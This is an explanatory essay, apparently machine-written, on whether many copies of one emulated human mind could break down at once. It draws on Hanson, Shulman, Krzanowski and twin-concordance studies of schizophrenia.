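# Could many copies of one emulated mind break down at the same time?

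## What a simultaneous breakdown of copied minds would be

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Researchers would scan the brain finely enough to recover its cells and their connections, turn the scan into a mathematical model of how the brain's activity changes over time, and run that model on a computer with a real or virtual body attached. If the model were good enough, it would think and behave as the person does. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, regard the result as a person, with memories that run up to the moment of the scan and possibly a claim to human rights. They take it as an axiom that emulation is possible, and the question of copied minds breaking down depends on the same assumption.

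Because an emulation is software, its owner could save its state and start it again on as many computers as were available. The saved state is the template, and each running emulation started from it is a copy. All copies of a template would start with the same memories, habits and weaknesses, and would develop differences only as they ran. No two animals are that similar. Even genetically identical roundworms differ in some of their chemical synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*).

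A copy's age also needs to be measured as subjective age, the amount of experience the mind has lived through, rather than in calendar time. A template saved at 35 and run for ten subjective years gives a mind of 45, even if the template was first stored for a century. Speed is subjective time divided by calendar time. At speed 1, a copy lives at the human rate. At speed 1,000, a subjective year takes about 8.8 hours, so a mental decline lasting five subjective years would take less than two days.

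Whoever runs a copy can reset it by ending it and starting a fresh one from the template. A reset gets rid of whatever has gone wrong since the template's owner saved it, but doesn't fix a weakness the template already had.

### Emulation, and how far it has got

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain, by whatever means. An emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

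This distinction matters for mental illness. A latent tendency to psychosis may not show in how a healthy thirty-year-old writes or behaves, so there would be no particular reason to expect a simulation fitted to that behaviour to fall ill later. An emulation would inherit the tendency if the scan captured the structures behind it.

Lifelike behaviour is also poor evidence of an emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a roundworm's wiring map to a mechanical model of a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly. They call it biologically meaningless and present it as a warning.

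As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, and it is doubtful that anybody has emulated any brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Models of it now crawl in a recognisable way, but Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have still not emulated its brain activity. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete wiring diagram of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Eon Systems had already put a fly model into a virtual body, where it walks to food, grooms itself and eats. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the model has about 140,000 simplified neurons,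 the engineers chose the links between brain and body by hand, and learning, hormones and internal states are largely missing. After a craze for such demonstrations, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, "We have not uploaded flies." Mineault's reason is that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength and delay. In the larval zebrafish, researchers have imaged the whole brain finely enough to see synapses, and have recorded activity from about 80% of it at once. In mice and humans, the largest pieces reconstructed at that resolution are about a cubic millimetre each. The human piece is about 0.00007% of the brain, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its neurons. A co-author of the 2025 survey, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects a human brain on a computer within decades, and the Allen Institute's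 *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate.

Zanichelli and colleagues note that most of today's brain models still lack neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that involves substances such as dopamine. Many psychiatric drugs act on this signalling. An emulation without it could hardly inherit a mental illness in anything like its usual form, but it might well have different mental problems.

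### What counts as a breakdown

A breakdown is a lasting loss of the ability to think, feel or act well enough to function. Psychosis, severe depression, dementia and a collapse of motivation all qualify. A brief lapse does not, and neither does a refusal to work, even by a million copies on the same day, since copies of one mind may well have the same reasons to strike.

A breakdown is simultaneous when it affects a large share of the copies within a stated period of calendar time. The claim means little unless both the share and the period are given as numbers. Suppose a million copies run at ordinary human speed, and each has an independent 1% chance of breaking down in any year. About 10,000 will break down over the year, or 27 a day, simply because the population is large. If 300,000 broke down in one week, something would have to be connecting them.

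The fault must also lie in the mind rather than in the program that runs it, and with emulations this is harder to establish than one might expect. Linssen and Koene describe several ways the computing can go wrong. The program moves the brain forward in small steps of time. If the steps are too long, the computed activity drifts away from what the model prescribes, but halving them typically doubles the amount of computation. Numerical precision involves a similar tradeoff. Computers today use 64 bits for a number by default, but some neural models work with 8 or fewer, which saves a lot of memory when there are so many synapses to store. Linssen and Koene add that effects too subtle to matter individually could have large consequences together. If an operator reduced accuracy everywhere to save computation and memory, the copies might become confused or listless, and a psychiatrist who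 interviewed them might diagnose an illness that the original person never had.

One way to tell whether the fault is in the program or the mind would be to run the sick copy's saved state on a better program, with shorter time steps and more precision. If the trouble clears up, the program was at fault, and if it persists, the fault is probably in the mind, though a subjective year on faulty software may have made that mind really ill. Running the original template through the same year on the better program would be a stronger check. Linssen and Koene expect rival operators to offer different versions of the same person at different prices, so some of this comparison might happen without anyone planning it. If the copies on one operator's version break down and those on another's stay well, the version is probably the cause.

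Errors made in scanning don't fit clearly into either category. Linssen and Koene give the example of software that misses some synapses as it traces neurons through the images. Memories probably depend on synapses, so the gaps could show up as amnesia. The original person never had this fault, but the template has it, and so does every copy on every computer. When asking whether copies would fail together, a scanning error therefore belongs with the weaknesses of the mind, although examining the original person could not have revealed it.

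### Four routes to the same result

An owner might run 10,000 copies of one bookkeeper, all from a template made when she was 35, starting them over several months and assigning them to different clients. A large share of them might break down in at least four ways, each of which would leave different records.

The person who was scanned may have had a hidden weakness, such as a tendency to severe depression. Every copy inherits it, but the copies lead different lives, so one may meet a trigger, such as a humiliating mistake or a long spell of lonely work, in its second year and another in its ninth. An observer would see the same illness recur at scattered times, with much the same symptoms. A weakness in the original mind can therefore cause most of the copies to break down eventually, without many of them doing so in the same week.

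A stressor that reaches all the copies does determine when breakdowns happen. Suppose the copies learn one morning that their owner will delete them at the end of the month. Breakdowns would cluster in the days after the announcement, among copies of every subjective age, and any copy that had not heard the news would carry on as before.

Early dementia would begin at a particular subjective age. If the bookkeeper's brain would develop it at 59, each copy, starting at 35, will develop it after about 24 subjective years, whatever work it has been doing. The breakdowns would therefore cluster by subjective age, but they would cluster by calendar date only if the copies started close together and ran at the same speed. The same cluster by subjective age would appear if 24 years of continuous running wore the copies out, regardless of their age. Nobody could distinguish the two causes with a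 single template, because each copy's age is always 35 plus the time it has run. Testing them separately would require a second template of the same woman, saved at a different age, perhaps 45.

Contagion is the spread of symptoms from one mind to others that see or hear of them. It does not require the copies to break down on the same date or at the same age. For example, one copy might become convinced that her hands are not her own. The copies who share her office would see this and begin to report the same thing, followed by the copies they correspond with. Breakdown would spread in an order that someone could trace through the message logs, and it would skip copies that had no contact with the others.

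Actual cases would probably involve a mixture of causes. If the owner told all 10,000 copies about the first few breakdowns on the same day, the rest would come in a burst instead of a wave, and investigators could no longer tell contagion from a common stressor by the dates alone. A weakness in the template could also underlie any of the patterns, since it would affect how many copies break down after hearing bad news or watching a colleague fall ill.

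### The example of "Lena"

The short story "Lena", which qntm published on his website in 2021, is written as an encyclopedia entry about the first human brain scan to run as software. People copy the scan freely and put it to work. A copy given ideal care develops dementia at 59, while a heavily worked copy develops other mental illnesses within one to two subjective years.

So the story has two clocks in it. The dementia is a weakness in the template that appears at a set age, and the illnesses of overwork come from a stressor that acts over elapsed time. Suppose that somebody started a thousand overworked copies on the same morning and ran them all at the same speed. If the story's figures held, most of them would fall ill within about a subjective year of one another, which at speed 1,000 is a little under nine hours. With staggered starts the same losses would come in a trickle. (That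 inference is not qntm's, whose story does not turn on copies failing in unison.)

The figures are fictional, so they are not evidence. Emulation isn't the story's subject either, according to qntm, who followed it in 2022 with an essay on his site titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading". In *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a discussion of the essay on the web forum MetaFilter, readers mostly thought the story was about how people treat one another today. "The uploading is far-fetched. The inhumanity is not," one of them wrote. Another pointed out that the story's title refers to a woman whose photograph engineers used for image-processing research without her consent, and later against her express wishes.

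### What there is to go on

A search found no study devoted to the simultaneous breakdown of copied minds. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey. Authors who discuss the inner lives of copies have usually focused on other questions, such as whether an emulated mind would stay sane, how it would age, or what would happen to an economy in which copies did most of the work, as the economist Robin Hanson has imagined. The opposing views on simultaneous breakdown therefore have to be assembled from remarks made in these discussions and attributed carefully. For example, an author who thinks that emulated minds would wear out with age has made a relevant claim, but has not thereby predicted that copies would fail together.

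## The case that copies would break down together

The case for simultaneous breakdown has to draw on arguments made for other purposes. One is that an emulation would inherit the brain's vulnerability to mental illness. Another is that a mind without a body would go insane, and a third is that any mind wears out with enough experience.

### Inherited proneness to illness

Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that emulations would be as prone to mental illness as people are. (Roman Krzanowski is a philosopher in Kraków, and Jacob Krzanowski a psychiatrist in London.) Their argument has three premises:

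1. The brain carries out every mental function.
2. Human brains are prone to mental disorders, in the sense that they tend naturally towards dysfunctional behaviour.
3. A whole brain emulation, by definition, reproduces the functions of the brain it models.

They conclude that an emulation has the same propensity for mental disorders as the original brain. They accept the third premise from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, along with the roadmap's other assumptions, such as that a computer can carry out all the relevant functions of the brain. They say the argument may fail if any of those assumptions is false. They leave out brains with a diagnosed disorder because an exact functional copy of an ill brain would obviously be ill. Their claim is therefore about healthy people, presumably the ones an owner would choose to copy.

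The third premise, as worded above, doesn't quite establish the conclusion, because a tendency to fail isn't obviously a function. A pump's function is to move water, and if its seals tend to leak, another pump could do the same job with better seals. But the roadmap also describes an emulation as something that will behave in the same way as the original brain, and Krzanowski and Krzanowski rely on that description too. A brain's behaviour includes its breakdowns, so the conclusion does follow from this stronger definition.

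However, this follows only for disorders whose causes the program models. Krzanowski and Krzanowski limit emulation to the brain functions that produce subjective mental states, which they assume are separable from the rest. An underactive thyroid, for example, can cause depression. An emulation whose virtual body had no thyroid would not develop that form of depression, even if the original person was going to.

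Krzanowski and Krzanowski mention a second source of disorder but don't pursue it. An emulation is an artefact, artefacts have flaws, and some of those flaws might look like mental disorders. This source may be more worrying for copies, because a flaw in the emulation program could affect the copies of everyone, while an inherited weakness affects only the copies of one person.

The harder step is from a capacity for illness to actual illness. As evidence for the second premise, Krzanowski and Krzanowski cite surveys in which 21% of American adults had a mental illness in 2020, and 5.6% a serious one. These figures show that human brains can fall ill, but not how many copies of a single brain would, because a survey of different people would find 21% in either of two cases. Every adult might have a 21% chance of illness each year, in which case about 2,100 of 10,000 copies would fall ill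 over the year, at scattered times. Or about a fifth of adults might have brains that will fall ill that year in almost any ordinary circumstances, while the rest are safe. Then nearly all the copies of a person in that fifth would fall ill, and almost no copies of anyone else.

Krzanowski and Krzanowski claim only that an emulation would face the same possibility of illness as the brain it models, and that researchers should study the problem. They don't choose between these readings, and neither claim requires them to.

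### A Stone Age mind without a body

Eli Dourado, a former student of Robin Hanson's, makes a much bolder claim in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, an objection to Hanson's forecast of an economy run by emulations. He argues that humans are Paleolithic apes who fit badly into the modern world. By his figures, 15% of people in developed countries are severely depressed. An emulation would not get heart disease or cancer, but it would have the same Stone Age brain in surroundings much stranger than an office.

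Dourado grants that an emulated mind's owner could help it by having the software simulate a Paleolithic diet and send the brain the signals it normally gets from sunlight and exercise. But he thinks that for every such factor the designers controlled, there might be thousands they had never considered. He writes that emulated minds "will almost certainly go insane", and he doubts that later attempts would go much better.

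If he is right, it doesn't matter whose brain the researchers scan. Everyone has a Stone Age brain, and every emulation lacks a biological body, so the copies of a placid person would go insane along with the copies of an anxious one. A reset wouldn't help either, since the fresh copy would start in the same conditions. His claim is much stronger than that of Krzanowski and Krzanowski, who allow that some templates might have a very low risk.

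But his evidence is weaker than his conclusion. If 15% of people are severely depressed in an environment that doesn't suit them, the other 85% are not, so a mismatch of that size seems to harm the vulnerable and leave most people functioning. For Dourado's conclusion to hold, the larger mismatch would have to overwhelm nearly everybody. That is possible, but the depression figures can't show it. Experiments on sensory isolation are more relevant. The thousands of unconsidered factors are also less decisive than they sound, because most differences between two environments have no effect on anyone's sanity. The number of factors matters less than whether they include something a mind can't do without. Dourado doesn't name such a thing, although he could fairly reply that the designers couldn't rule one out in advance.

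"Disembodied" may also be the wrong word. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts that most emulations will work in virtual offices and spend their leisure in virtual surroundings of great comfort and beauty. A mind with a convincing virtual body has lost much less than one with no body at all. Dourado's worry then becomes one about the quality of the simulation, which the designers could improve if they could work out what was missing.

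### Minds that wear out with experience

Hanson expects emulated minds to age, even on perfect hardware. His general hypothesis, in *Why Does Software Rot?*, is that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this tendency in brains, software, product designs, species and individual cells.

Hanson's clearest example is software. He divides a system into content, which is easy to add or change without disturbing the rest, and architecture, which is everything else. In an accounting program, a new tax rate would be content, while the assumption that every client uses a single currency might be architecture, because thousands of later features depend on it. The more content a system has, the harder it becomes to change the architecture, until starting again is cheaper. Programmers call this decline software rot. They can slow it by refactoring,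 or reorganising the code without changing what it does. But in a later post Hanson says attempts to stop it altogether have succeeded mostly in small, simple systems, in stable environments, or at enormous cost.

He thinks something similar happens as people age and shift from fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, to crystallized intelligence, their accumulated knowledge and skill. A bookkeeper with eighty years' experience might be very good with the accounts she knows but struggle badly with a new system. If learning itself causes the shift, an emulation would go through it too, even if it lost no neurons.

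Hanson's estimates of how long this would take vary. In *The Age of Em*, he writes that an emulation would become uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries, though he calls this figure a guess. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, he put its useful career at perhaps one subjective century. On the podcast *The Jim Rutt Show*, he pointed out that a subjective century takes about a month at 1,000 times human speed. Nobody has lived for two centuries, so there is no direct evidence for either estimate.

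The computer scientist Daniel Lemire rejects the hypothesis altogether. In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, he points to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Over 14,000 programmers have contributed to its more than 20 million lines of code. They add to it constantly, yet he considers it thousands of times more flexible than it used to be. He credits modularity, the division of a system into parts that people can repair or replace separately. If updates damaged software, he argues, we should be able to measure a program's "age", and heavily developed programs should decay faster than neglected ones, but he believes the neglected ones decay faster. He attributes much of people's mental decline to physical damage such as inflammation and lost neurons, which an artificial intelligence would be unlikely to suffer.

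Hanson replies that systems such as Linux last because their core architecture suits a stable problem and rarely has to change. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since any old system that still works well can be said to have an architecture that suits its problem. It also weakens the prediction for emulated workers, because an emulated bookkeeper whose job stayed the same could presumably keep doing it well for a very long time.

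Other critics doubt that a brain is enough like a program for the comparison to work. In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), an exchange on the Extropy mailing list, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that programmers write conventional software in detail, whereas a brain organises itself from a few principles and is highly modular. He expected that engineers could keep an emulation's important memories and clear out the clutter. Hanson answered that nobody knows whether the brain is more modular than ordinary software, or whether it depends on only a few principles.

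Some readers of Hanson's blog raised a related objection based on neural networks, the learning systems behind most current AI. They argued that a half-finished change to ordinary code usually breaks it, but a neural network changes by small steps and works at every stage, so it can build new skills on old ones. Human brains improve for decades while taking on one task after another, and when they do decline, so do muscles, livers and the rest of the body, which don't age because of too much learning. Hanson answered that neural networks also have some architecture, and that cell ageing may not explain all of the mental decline. He has also noted that machine learning systems trained in one domain usually find it harder to learn a very different one.

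These critics seem right that the analogy can't settle the matter. Human ageing combines the effects of experience and cell damage, and an emulation might have only the first. Hanson even says in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that artificial software rots faster than brain software because it relies more on modularity. If so, the history of software is a poor guide to how long an emulated mind would last. Hanson was still defending the general idea, however, in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast episode about why large programs decay.

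Even if Hanson is right, he is describing a gradual decline, not a collapse. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, his emulations slowly lose the ability to learn new skills until they can't earn enough to pay for their own computing. Since competition keeps wages close to that cost, a fairly small disadvantage could end the career of a worker who is still perfectly sane. Hanson expects older emulations to be calmer and less neurotic than younger ones, and he expects those that can afford it to retire to a slower, cheaper speed.

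### What would make the failures coincide

Dourado, like Krzanowski and Krzanowski, gives reasons why copies might fall ill but doesn't say when. Hanson doesn't predict illness, but he expects employers who need large numbers of similar workers to copy whole teams, whose members start together, spend their free time mostly with one another, and end or retire together. Retiring together doesn't imply breaking down together, but the members would pass through every subjective age at almost the same time, and if they ran at high speed, even a slow decline would look abrupt from outside.

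Suppose an owner starts 10,000 copies of a 35-year-old on the same morning, running at 1,000 times human speed, and each becomes unable to function at some subjective age between 130 and 150. The first failures would come after about five weeks, and all 10,000 copies would fail within about a week of that. At ordinary human speed, the same failures would be spread over twenty years.

Hanson's argument leads to that result only if the copies' decline continues past lost competitiveness to real incapacity, and does so before they retire. Retired copies run more slowly, which would spread out their failures. The copies could also all become useless on the day their owner introduced a new system, if long experience had left them unable to learn it, though they would then be closer to unemployed than to ill.

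Krzanowski and Krzanowski's argument holds only if the template has a high risk of breakdown under the conditions in which the copies live. Something must also make the copies break down at about the same time, such as a common stressor or an illness with a fairly definite age of onset.

Dourado's argument applies to every copy. He expects an emulated mind to go insane rapidly, and concludes that emulation would never provide cheap labour. But if insanity set in that quickly, the first few copies would go insane and nobody would have much reason to make a million more. A mass breakdown would require the problem to stay hidden until the owner had started a large number of copies, and then to appear in most of them after about the same amount of subjective time.

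## The case that selection, testing and resetting would prevent it

To reduce the risk of a mass breakdown, an owner could choose minds that had stayed sane under pressure, run a few copies ahead of the rest to see what went wrong, and end every copy before problems had time to develop. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, and Robin Hanson between them describe all three practices. These practices are the best reason to think that an owner could prevent a mass breakdown, though neither writer presents them as a safeguard against one.

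### Shulman's procedure

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers which emulations would do best in an unregulated market. He expects the winners to be groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, and he calls such a group a superorganism. Its members would accept the following routine, which most people would try to escape:

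1. The owner saves a worker's state regularly and picks out the moment when she was at her most productive.
2. The owner starts copies from that state and tests them exhaustively, using psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of the running software.
3. When a short task comes in, a fresh copy does it while still at its peak.
4. The owner deletes that copy and gives its computing power to another fresh one.

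The routine could increase output a lot, because people work much less well when tired, distracted or bored, and not at all while asleep. Shulman guesses that it might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

The tests in step 2 are meant to check a copy's loyalty rather than its health. Shulman worries that copies with different experiences would come to want different things, and deleting them early prevents this. Early deletion would also prevent any illness that takes time to develop. A copy that lives for an hour can't develop a depression that takes months of lonely work to bring on. Salamon describes the same method in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. Someone who has saved herself at a good moment and later feels a bit different can "reboot from disk".

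Hanson had already suggested something similar for insanity in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He wrote that emulations "might go crazy in some now unknown way" after hundreds or thousands of subjective years, and that investors might then pay to train only backups saved before the critical age. Someone would first have to find out what that age was, presumably by letting some minds pass it.

### Selection, archives and short lives

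Hanson's later forecast adds competition between minds. He calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Their members would be about as exceptional as heads of state or Olympic gold medallists. He expects them to be non-neurotic as well as clever and conscientious, because calm people tend to be more productive. A mind that often broke down would lose its customers before anyone had made many copies of it.

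The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had not taken selection far enough. He asked why employers who could copy anyone wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain. But a worker who never complains may be unusually hardy or may be slow to report that something is wrong, and an owner who selected for this trait would probably get some of each.

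Selection also concentrates whatever risk it fails to remove. If 1,000 clans shared ten billion jobs equally, each would have ten million workers, who would all share any hidden weakness. Competition also acts only on weaknesses that have already appeared. Hanson expects most emulations to have a subjective age of 50 or more, so competition would have had time to weed out many illnesses of early adulthood, but much less time to weed out a dementia that begins at 59.

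In Hanson's forecast, copies he calls spurs do most of the work. They are made at the start of a working day and end or retire by its close, and many do a single task lasting a subjective hour. They cost employers a half or a third as much as other workers, but they lose the chance to learn from their work. A spur starts from a worker as she is that morning, whereas Shulman would repeatedly restart copies from the same chosen moment. If the worker has been getting slowly more depressed for a year, her spurs will be depressed too.

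Archives would help with that. Hanson calculates that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, which would leave about 105,000 saved states after a subjective year. If a worker broke down at the end of that year, going back only five minutes would probably be useless, because a mind on the edge of collapse would collapse again. Her owner could instead restart her from the middle of the year under better conditions and see whether she stayed well. He could then try a later state if she did, or an earlier one if she didn't, halving the range each time. About 17 restarts would locate the last state from which she could recover.

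Hanson also points out that an emulation can watch older copies of itself in the same job to get a good picture of its own future. If no older copy existed, an owner could make a scout by running one copy at high speed. At 1,000 times human speed, the scout would reach a dementia due after 24 subjective years in less than nine days. A scout is the best protection against ageing of all these proposals, and only a careless owner would let 10,000 copies reach an age that no scout had reached before them.

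### A thousand tested hours

Suppose the bookkeeper's owner runs test copies for 1,000 subjective hours each, and all of them stay well. He then runs 10,000 copies at ordinary human speed for one eight-hour session a day, and resets them after each session. Over a year they complete 3.65 million sessions and live through more than 3,300 years between them, but no copy gets past the first eight of the 1,000 tested hours. Copies that ran continuously without resets would pass 1,000 hours in six weeks.

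Under this regime, copies would never develop dementia or wear out, and strain could not build up from one day to the next. A copy that did break down would be gone by the end of its shift.

But each 1,000-hour test gives less assurance than its length suggests, because only the first eight hours resemble a shift. After that, the mind being tested has been running longer than any working copy ever will. The owner could use the same computing time to run 125 separate eight-hour tests, each with a different angry client or piece of bad news. Those would better cover what his workers will face, although the estimated risk would still be above zero even if the copies passed every test.

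### What the tests could miss

High speed makes it easy to test a mind over a long period, but not under realistic conditions. The bookkeeper needs clients and colleagues, and human ones are far too slow to take part in a test run at 1,000 times human speed. Hanson thinks that intelligent simulated characters would usually be too expensive. Without them, the owner might learn only that she can tolerate working alone.

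She might also guess that it was a test. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations they can't tell from reality, and to be especially loyal and reliable in unusual situations because they suspect they are in a simulation. That suspicion would help an employer prevent theft, but it could make illness harder for a psychiatrist to detect, since a copy that expects to lose future work if it seems ill has a reason to hide its symptoms. Inspecting the software directly could reveal the illness, but only if somebody knew how to recognise it in a brain's activity.

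Crude faults would show up in the first few copies. In 1994 Hanson expected most early, not-quite-good-enough brain models to go crazy or attempt suicide, for example because they got the hormonal control of emotion wrong. Any weaknesses left after testing would be ones whose triggers nobody had thought to try.

Resetting may even make such a trigger more dangerous. Copies that run for years meet different people and learn different lessons, and some may find ways to cope. Reset copies begin every shift as the same woman in the same mood. If an announcement would break her within eight hours, it would probably break most of the copies that heard it. The next day's copies would also hear it for the first time, so none could get used to it. The owner would have to suppress the news, or find a copy that had taken it well and save her as the new template.

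Deleting the copies at the end of the shift could trigger a breakdown. Shulman relies on finding people who don't mind being deleted. He cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies. If the bookkeeper believed that the person dies, 10,000 copies might feel the same dread at the end of every shift.

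### Work that takes a long time to learn

Shulman's routine suits short tasks best. For longer jobs, he suggests taking a new snapshot once the worker has learned what she needs, and making the short-lived copies from that. If the bookkeeper spends 600 hours learning a client's accounts, her owner can save her then and still have 400 tested hours left. But if she must remember each day's work, her owner has to save her every evening, and she will use up the 1,000 tested hours in 125 shifts. After that, he is running a mind older than any he has tested. He could run a scout ahead of her, but it could not practise on next year's accounts because they don't exist yet.

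Members of an internet forum ran into the same difficulty in 2011 when they discussed resetting an emulated scientist after every subjective hour. Each copy would pass on its results to the next in a virtual book. Critics replied that the copies would need longer and longer to read the growing book, until they had no time left for research. Longer runs would allow more reading but would also give the mind more time to change. Another objection was that a copy could come to resent the resets and write down a plan for ending them. Presumably it could pass on its despair in the same way.

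In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson argued that Shulman's proposed system, built on brief copies of one central mind, would innovate much less. Copies given different tasks adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the copy that specialises in it. Hanson also thought that pushing minds towards total loyalty would weaken other traits, such as mental agility, and that ordinary contracts and property rights would secure most of the benefits. For example, copies could agree before their creation that their lives would end when they could no longer pay to continue them.

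A copy on those terms could keep running as long as it earned enough to support itself, so nobody would reset it every evening. Hanson's specialists would therefore be more varied than Shulman's copies, but older and more exposed to any problems that come with age. They might not vary much, though, because Hanson says in a note added to the post that all the workers in some range of tasks would naturally be copies of one intensely trained emulation. A whole occupation could then share a weakness, including any that the training had introduced.

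### Competition and the price of insanity

Shulman gives a reason to doubt that owners would put sanity first. He expects them to test teaching methods, and software changes that mimic drugs, surgery or different genes, on thousands or millions of copies. Most of the altered copies would be impaired or mentally ill, and owners would delete those and keep the few that worked better. But some changes might raise both productivity and the risk of insanity. When wages barely cover the cost of computing, an owner who refuses such a change may go out of business, so competition could force nearly all owners to adopt it.

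Resetting makes owners more likely to accept a risk of breakdown, because each breakdown loses them at most one shift's work. Suppose a change raises output by 5% but causes a breakdown in 1% of eight-hour runs. The owner still comes out about 4% ahead. The average gain is the same if all 10,000 copies break down together on one day in a hundred, so an owner who looked only at average output would accept that too.

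Shulman thinks that avoiding this kind of competition might take a strong worldwide authority. He suggests that teams of regularly reset copies could enforce its rules. Each team would include copies from every member of the ruling coalition, because rival powers would not trust one another's inspectors. A mixed team would also be more likely to keep working if all the copies of one mind broke down.

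## How often identical twins share a mental illness

Whether most copies of one mind would break down depends partly on how far mental illness is determined before the person is scanned. The best evidence comes from identical twins, who develop from one fertilised egg and have almost the same DNA at the start of life. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If a patient's identical twin nearly always falls ill too, the illness would probably have developed whatever happened to them, but if the twin is at no more risk than a stranger, luck or experience must have caused it.

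Twin studies can therefore help to settle whether everyone has a similar risk of mental illness or a vulnerable minority bears most of it, which the survey figures that Krzanowski and Krzanowski cite could not. The answer seems to be somewhere in between, with the risk more concentrated in a vulnerable minority for schizophrenia than for depression.

### Two ways of counting

Concordance measures how often twins share a disorder, and researchers calculate it in two ways. Suppose they find six pairs of identical twins in which at least one twin is ill:

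| Pair | First twin | Second twin | Ill twins | Ill twins with an ill co-twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ill | ill | 2 | 2 |
| B | ill | ill | 2 | 2 |
| C | ill | well | 1 | 0 |
| D | well | ill | 1 | 0 |
| E | ill | well | 1 | 0 |
| F | well | ill | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 8 | 4 |

Pairwise concordance is the share of these pairs in which both twins are ill: two out of six, or 33%. Probandwise concordance is the share of ill twins whose co-twin is also ill: four out of eight, or 50%. (A proband is a patient through whom researchers find a family. Strictly, they count a pair twice only if they found each twin independently.)

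The probandwise figure is more useful for copies because it gives the chance that one twin has the disorder if the other does. The choice of method makes a large difference in real data too. *Genetic and environmental factors of schizophrenia and autism spectrum disorder* (Imamura, Morimoto and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of eight studies of schizophrenia in identical twins, in which pairwise concordance was 28% (97 of 341) and probandwise concordance was 40% (163 of 405). All concordances below are probandwise unless labelled otherwise.

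### Why a heritability of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of co-twins fall ill

Heritability is the share of the variation between people in a particular population that genetic differences account for. For a disorder that people either have or don't have, researchers usually estimate it with the liability-threshold model. The model assumes that everyone has some liability to the disorder, a tendency that combines many small genetic and environmental influences. Liability follows a bell curve, and people whose liability passes a threshold fall ill.

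The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. The share of people who ever develop the disorder fixes the threshold. If it is 1%, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average.
2. Researchers work out how closely twins' liabilities must correlate to produce the concordance they observed. They do this separately for identical and fraternal twins.
3. They subtract the fraternal correlation from the identical one and double the result. This gives the heritability, on the assumption that both kinds of twins share their surroundings to the same extent.

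Suppose that the disorder affects 1% of people, its heritability is 79%, and a shared upbringing makes no difference. The liabilities of identical twins then have a correlation of 0.79. People develop the disorder if their liability is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Most patients are only just past that threshold, so their average liability is about 2.67. Their co-twins' liabilities average 0.79 times that, or about 2.1, which is higher than about 98% of people's but still below the threshold. Most co-twins therefore stay well, and the model gives a concordance of about 36%.

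High heritability is therefore compatible with low concordance. A patient's identical twin has 36 times the ordinary risk of the disorder but will probably never develop it.

### Schizophrenia

Hilker, Helenius and colleagues (2018), in *Heritability of Schizophrenia and Schizophrenia Spectrum*, linked Denmark's twin register to its psychiatric register and followed the records of 31,524 twin pairs, born between 1951 and 2000, until June 2011. The youngest twins were then about ten, so counting them as healthy would have missed any who fell ill later. The researchers corrected for this by giving extra weight to twins with complete records, to stand in for similar twins whose follow-up ended early.

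The researchers found a concordance for schizophrenia of 33% in identical twins and 7% in fraternal twins. They estimated its heritability at 79%, and that of a broader group of related disorders at 73%. Medical Xpress' *Largest twin study pins nearly 80 percent of schizophrenia risk on heritability* (2017) quotes the journal's editor as saying that earlier heritability estimates had ranged from 50% to 80%.

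Older studies mostly found higher concordances. Henriksen, Nordgaard and Jansson (2017), in *Genetics of Schizophrenia*, report 48% for identical twins and 17% for fraternal twins in European studies from 1963 to 1987. European and Japanese studies from the 1990s found 41% to 65% for identical twins. Some of the older samples were very small. A concordance of 50% from Nagasaki, which Imamura and colleagues also cite, comes from 18 pairs. Studies that recruited hospital patients may also have included more severe cases on average than a national register does, and the co-twins of severe cases may be at higher risk. I expect small samples and severity both explain part of the gap, though differences in diagnosis probably contributed too.

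In *Concordance of positive, negative and disorganised psychotic syndromes in five twin samples*, Cardno, Marshall and colleagues (2026) grouped patients by symptoms instead of diagnosis. For delusions combined with hallucinations, concordance was 38–41% in identical twins and about 6% in fraternal twins. Heritability was 81% in the one sample that allowed an estimate.

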